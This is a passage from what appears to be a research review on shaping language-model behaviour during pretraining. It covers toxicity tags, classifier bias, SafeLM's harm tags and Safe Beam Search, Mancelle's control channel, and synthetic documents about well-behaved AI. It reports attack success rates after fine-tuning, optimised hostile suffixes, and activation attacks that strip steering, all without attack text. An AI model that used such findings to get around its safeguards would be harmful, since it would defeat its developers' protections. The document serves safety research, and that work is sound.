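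A later comparison was less favorable to MEDA and INST. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained models of about a billion parameters on C4, a cleaned web corpus, with varying amounts of 4chan text added. It then tried to make the models less toxic by steering, which shifts some of a model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity. The baselines were MEDA, INST, supervised fine-tuning and DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The evaluation used 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and 3,000 from ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and the last column gives the prediction loss on ordinary web text.

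| Method | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| MEDA | 22.0 | 28.3 | 2.71 |
| INST | 19.0 | 30.1 | 2.73 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan text, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |

The labels roughly halved toxicity on ToxiGen, where fine-tuning barely helped. On RealToxicityPrompts they had little effect, and INST improved on clean data by only 3%. The rise in loss corresponds to a 12% to 14% increase in perplexity, the exponential of the loss. Prabhumoye and colleagues, by contrast, had reported an increase of under 1% for INST.

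Part of the difference may be due to the set-up. Li and colleagues describe MEDA as writing the actual score, the variant that had performed badly in NVIDIA's tests, and they trained their models on 20 to 26 billion tokens, about a tenth as many as NVIDIA used. Their version of INST is closer to the original, so its weak result on RealToxicityPrompts is harder to attribute to the set-up. Their main finding still supports the reason for tagging toxic text instead of deleting it. Up to a point, models trained on more 4chan text became less toxic under steering.

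### The classifier behind the tags

The accuracy of a toxicity tag depends on the classifier that assigns it. The Perspective API counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Gehman and colleagues checked its scores against their own judgement on 100 web documents and 100 texts written by GPT-2. The scores matched their judgement for 88% of the web documents and 80% of the GPT-2 texts, so the classifier was less reliable on model-generated text, which is what researchers most often use it to measure.

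The Perspective API's errors also affect some groups more than others. For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 after removing documents that the API scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left only 22% of the documents. Filtering made the models worse at predicting text in general, and more so for text about actresses than about actors, text about minority ethnic groups than about European Americans, and tweets in African-American English than in white-aligned English.

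The DeepMind team found these losses of coverage when studying filtering, and it didn't test tags. A tagged model still learns from the text that a filter would remove, so it need not lose the ability to write about these groups. But the problem can return when someone supplies the non-toxic label, which in theory makes the model imitate the text that a filter would have kept. If the classifier wrongly marks many harmless sentences about gay people as toxic, a model given the non-toxic label will tend to avoid the subject. The user can at least leave the label off, which isn't possible with a filtered model.

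The findings on false positives concern the classifier, so they also apply to tags. Among the texts from the most strictly filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". After strong measures against toxicity, human raters judged most high-scoring texts to be harmless. Very low toxicity scores are hard to interpret because a growing part of the remaining measured toxicity is classifier error. Khorramrouz and colleagues report that Google acknowledged higher toxicity for some groups, including Jews, Muslims and LGBTQ+ people. If Google measured this with the Perspective API, part of the difference could come from the classifier.

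The Perspective API is still running in early December 2026, but its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as the last day of service and offers no direct help with migration. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for research that relies on such services for measurement. Even if Google now published the missing threshold and unit of text, outside researchers would soon be unable to compute the scores unless Google also released the version of the classifier it used for PaLM 2.

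## Harm tags under fine-tuning and hostile prompts: SafeLM and Mancelle

Korbak's team and NVIDIA measured toxicity in models straight out of pretraining. Developers then train a model to follow instructions, and customers may fine-tune it again. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, so a label that works after pretraining may fail in the finished product. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and DatologyAI tested this with SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. According to its model card, locuslab's *safelm 1.7b*, it was trained on 600 billion tokens.

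Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web text for harm from 0 (safe) to 5. They took the higher of two scores, one from a language model and one from a small classifier trained on GPT-4o-mini's judgements. Taking the higher score catches more harmful text but also raises more false alarms. Language models can give odd harm scores. One that the team tried gave an article about robotic sunglasses a 4, citing self-harm and radiation. The team has released the small classifier, so others can compute at least that score.

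Most of the work was rewriting the text. A language model rewrote passages scored 1 to 3 to add context and warnings. It turned the worst passages, scored 4 or 5, into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into articles about why such requests are wrong. The team also inserted a tag reading "potentially unsafe content" into unsafe text only, at random positions amounting to 5% of its length. Rates of 3% and 10% worked less well.

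### A tag that detects harm

CTRL's codes and Korbak's good token come before the text and tell the model what to write. SafeLM's tag comes in the middle of the text, and the model learns to predict it like any other token. Users never put it in a prompt. The useful quantity is the probability that the model gives it:

p(tag next | text so far) ≈ 0.05 · p(unsafe | text so far)

This holds for an ideal model because tags appear at about one position in twenty in unsafe text and never in safe text. The last factor is p(c | context) from the mixture formula. Hostile words raise that factor, which is a weakness for a label in the prompt but necessary for a detector. Dearnaley had proposed much the same detector for deceit.

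The team used this probability to choose between possible answers. Ordinary beam search builds several versions of an answer in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. Safe Beam Search adds a check at every token:

1. The model extends each partial answer with several likely next tokens.
2. For each of the resulting candidates, it computes the probability that the tag would come next.
3. The search drops the half of the candidates with the highest tag probability.
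4. It keeps the most probable of the remaining candidates and starts again from them.

The search ranks candidates against each other, so it drops half of them even when all are harmless and keeps some even when all are harmful. A fixed threshold would instead rely on the tag's absolute probability, which in theory should shrink as an untagged answer grows. In training, a hundred tokens of unsafe text would contain no tag only about 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰), so a long answer without tags resembles safe text, whatever it contains. Ranking is slower, since the model has to process every candidate and not just the ones it keeps.

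### Attack success after training on mathematics

Maini and colleagues trained each model to follow instructions, using data that included some examples of refusal. They then fine-tuned it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which it complied, before and after. Even the model with standard pretraining complied with only 1.6% of harmful requests before the GSM8K fine-tuning, but it complied with 38.8% afterwards. Testing the chat models only before this fine-tuning would have missed nearly all of the difference between the methods.

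| Pretraining | Attack success after fine-tuning on mathematics |
|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% |
| Safe data only | 43.8% |
| Safe data and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with tags and Safe Beam Search | about 8% |

Deleting the unsafe text worsened the results, which fits the case for keeping bad text in some form. The researchers think that a model trained without unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. The 20.0% figure is doubtful, because the paper's charts show 23.0% for the same model. The paper's text also attributes the largest gain to moral education, but the rewriting and the refusals each contributed more by either figure.

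The last step adds the tags to the training data and also replaces ordinary sampling with the special search. The table has no row for a tagged model with ordinary sampling, so the fall from 20% or 23% to 8% can only be credited to the two changes together. The search requires the tags, but the tags alone might do little. This matters for anyone who releases the weights, because users can choose ordinary sampling.

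Maini and colleagues also tried adding the tags only during instruction training, after standard pretraining. Attack success after fine-tuning on mathematics was about 30%, nearly four times as high as with tags in pretraining. They conclude that the tags must be introduced in pretraining. But the model with late tags had also not been trained on the rewritten text, the refusals and the moral education, which on their own had brought the rate down to 20% or 23%, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the timing of the tags.

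Training on the rewritten data seems to have made the model little or no less useful. Average accuracy on nine general benchmarks was 42.8% with raw data and 42.9% with all the rewritten material, and the model did not refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. However, the benchmark comparison leaves out the tagged model and the search, and the search is the part most likely to lower accuracy because it discards half its options at every token.

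### When to introduce the tags

Several of the same researchers later varied when these interventions began. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the tags, rewritten text and refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. Each model saw only safe text until then. They tested every model with both ordinary sampling and Safe Beam Search.

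| Test | Best start with ordinary sampling | Best start with Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | 20% | 0% |
| Hostile suffixes optimised against each model | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

In three of the four tests, the search did best when tagging started early in training. This is probably because the search needs a reliable tag probability, and a model that sees the tag throughout training gets more practice at predicting it. Consistent with this, a simple classifier using the models' internal activations could separate safe from unsafe text most easily in models that had seen tags from the start. For ordinary sampling, the researchers hypothesize that a model may absorb safety training better once it has a general grasp of language.

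The exception in the last row is awkward for a method meant to resist attack. When a computer searched for the text most likely to make each model comply, the models trained with tags from the start were clearly easier to break than those given tags later, even with the special search. Sam and colleagues found this surprising and do not explain it.

The study also shares a weakness with Korbak's comparison, because timing and quantity change together. Starting at 60% leaves 240 billion tokens of treated data, while starting at 0% leaves 600 billion. The researchers reply, correctly, that more treated data did not consistently make the models safer, which suggests that timing has some effect of its own. But all the safety measures started at the same time, so the study can't identify the best starting point for the tags alone.

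### Mancelle's separate control channel

SafeLM's tag shares two weaknesses with the earlier labels. The developers had to decide before pretraining to mark harm, and the tag is in the same text stream as a hostile user's input. Castillo and colleagues designed Mancelle to address both weaknesses. They named it after a nineteenth-century car, one of the first with a steering wheel.

They address the first weakness with a large vocabulary of labels. They ran the training text through Gemma, an open Google model, and used a sparse autoencoder, a network that broke Gemma's internal activations down into 65,536 separate features. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable property of the text. The team then discarded the unclear features, merged near-duplicates and selected for coverage. This left 844 units for the larger model, Mancelle-3B, each with a description in plain English.

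The labels apply to segments of 128 tokens. For each segment, the model receives a signal that gives every unit one of three values:

- **+1** for some of the units that are most active in the coming segment;
- **−1** for some of the units that are absent from it;
- **0** for all the others, which the model does not see.

Unlike Korbak's two tokens, this signal can mark dozens of properties at once. To steer toward a new concept, a user supplies example texts or a one-sentence description, and software converts them into a mixture of units, so the concept needs no label of its own. However, the 844 units must be able to express the concept. Because Gemma read each segment in isolation, a property that depends on outside facts, such as whether a statement is a lie, would be hard to capture. When the researchers described a concept to avoid, the model moved toward it, but reversing the sign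 of the ordinary signal worked well.

Fixing the second weakness required a change of architecture. A separate encoder network processes the signal, and the network that writes the text can read the encoder's output at every layer but sends nothing back. When a label is in the same stream as a hostile prompt, the prompt can alter the model's internal representation of the label. With a separate encoder, the prompt can still influence the text, but it cannot alter the encoded signal.

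A channel that the text can't alter is of little use if the model ignores it. Castillo and colleagues therefore worked out how far the signal can lower the training loss. For a segment Y with context C and signal F, the most that the signal can save is

I(Y; F | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F)

where H is the entropy, the loss that a perfect predictor would still incur. To increase this saving, they cut 15% of the boundaries between segments and shuffled the continuations, so that a passage about bridges might suddenly turn into one about bread. The earlier text is then useless as a guide to the topic, and the model has to consult the signal. In a test with small models, this splicing made steering at full strength about 12% stronger without affecting fluency, though it did little for robustness.

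When no one supplies a steering signal, Mancelle predicts the features of the next segment from the text so far and uses that prediction as the signal. This gives the text some influence over the channel again. The team acknowledges that an attacker might exploit this, but expects that doing so would require access to the model's internals.

### How well the channel holds

To test steering, Castillo and colleagues asked models ordinary questions while steering them toward an unrelated concept. A language model then scored how strongly the concept appeared in each answer, from 0 to 2. In one example, the question was why Kobe beef is so expensive and the concept was loans and mortgages. Mancelle-3B replied that the cost was "as hefty as the balance on a high-interest corporate loan". Attackers then added text to the question to remove the concept from the answer.

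Against an attacker who saw only the replies, Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its concept score. Qwen2.5-3B, a much more heavily trained model that got its steering instruction in the prompt, kept 26%. The strongest comparison model was Pythia-2.8B, an older open model that the team had fine-tuned on the same steered conversations, with the instruction in the prompt. It kept 85% and had steered more strongly than Mancelle before the attack. The gap was wider against an attacker who could compute the model's gradients, with Pythia's score falling from 1.66 to 0.56 and Mancelle's from 1.30 to 1.06.

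These models differ in many ways besides the control channel, so the comparison at 400 million parameters is more informative. It compares Mancelle-400M, which has 412 million parameters and an earlier vocabulary of 2,074 units, with an ordinary model that has 399 million parameters and the same training data and recipe. The best concept score with readable text was 1.51 for Mancelle and 0.93 for the ordinary model. One method raised the ordinary model's score to 1.43, but its fluency fell to 0.05 out of 2. After the attacks, Mancelle scored between 1.25 and 1.50, and the ordinary model never scored more than 0.83. The ordinary model kept about the same share of its starting score as Mancelle did, because it could be steered only weakly to begin with.

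This is good evidence that building control into pretraining gives stronger steering than adding it afterwards, and that the steering survives hostile text. It doesn't show that the separate encoder made the difference. Testing that would require comparison with a model pretrained with the same features as ordinary tokens in its text, as in CTRL or Korbak, but the matched control model had no such labels in pretraining.

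The protection also covers only attacks made through the model's inputs. Attackers who could write directly into Mancelle's activations weakened its steering about as much as they weakened other methods. In one test, an attack that could freely set certain internal vectors cut the concept score from 1.33 to 0.38.

Mancelle's control comes with a loss of general ability. On a combined benchmark score, the 3B model got 0.317 and the fine-tuned Pythia 0.338, a small drop that the researchers attribute to repeating the same training data nearly ten times. At 400 million parameters the gap was wider, 0.154 against 0.221, but the control model had trained on the same documents for the same number of steps, so repetition is a poor explanation there. The researchers estimate that labelling enough text to avoid repetition would take about half as much computing power as pretraining.

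For alignment, the larger gap is that the tests measured control over concepts such as loans or rental services, which are close to what CTRL's codes controlled. Keeping mortgages in an answer about beef while under attack is a demanding test of control, but SafeLM's attack success rate measures a different task, refusing harmful requests under attack.

### Changing what the corpus says

Much of SafeLM's improvement came from rewriting the text, before any tags were added. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) relied only on the content of the corpus, with no labels to supply or block. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. They added synthetic documents to one model's data, making up about 1% of it. These included news articles, lectures and stories in which an AI system faces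 a high-stakes decision and behaves well. They hoped that a model that had read about well-behaved AI assistants would act like one when told that it was an AI assistant.

The evaluation used 4,174 short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. For the 2,671 scenarios that matched the topics of the added documents, the share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. For the remaining 1,503, which had no matching documents, it fell from 40% to 6%, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. Removing most discussion of AI from the corpus helped less, reducing the shares to 31% and 22%.

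These percentages can't be compared with SafeLM's, which measure how often a model carried out harmful requests, because Tice and colleagues measured which of two written options a model picked. Guessing would give 50% on their test, so the untreated model's 45% may reflect random choice as much as a tendency toward bad behavior. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that such questions are a simple measure and that their models are too weak for realistic tests of an AI agent.

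The effect persisted after further training. Both models received the same instruction and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the added documents chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them. Average scores on general benchmarks fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

Timing mattered much less for the documents Tice and colleagues used than it seemed to for SafeLM's tags. When they added the documents only in a short extra stage at the end of pretraining, the finished model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were there throughout. A developer could therefore revise such documents and retest them on an existing model without paying for a new pretraining run.
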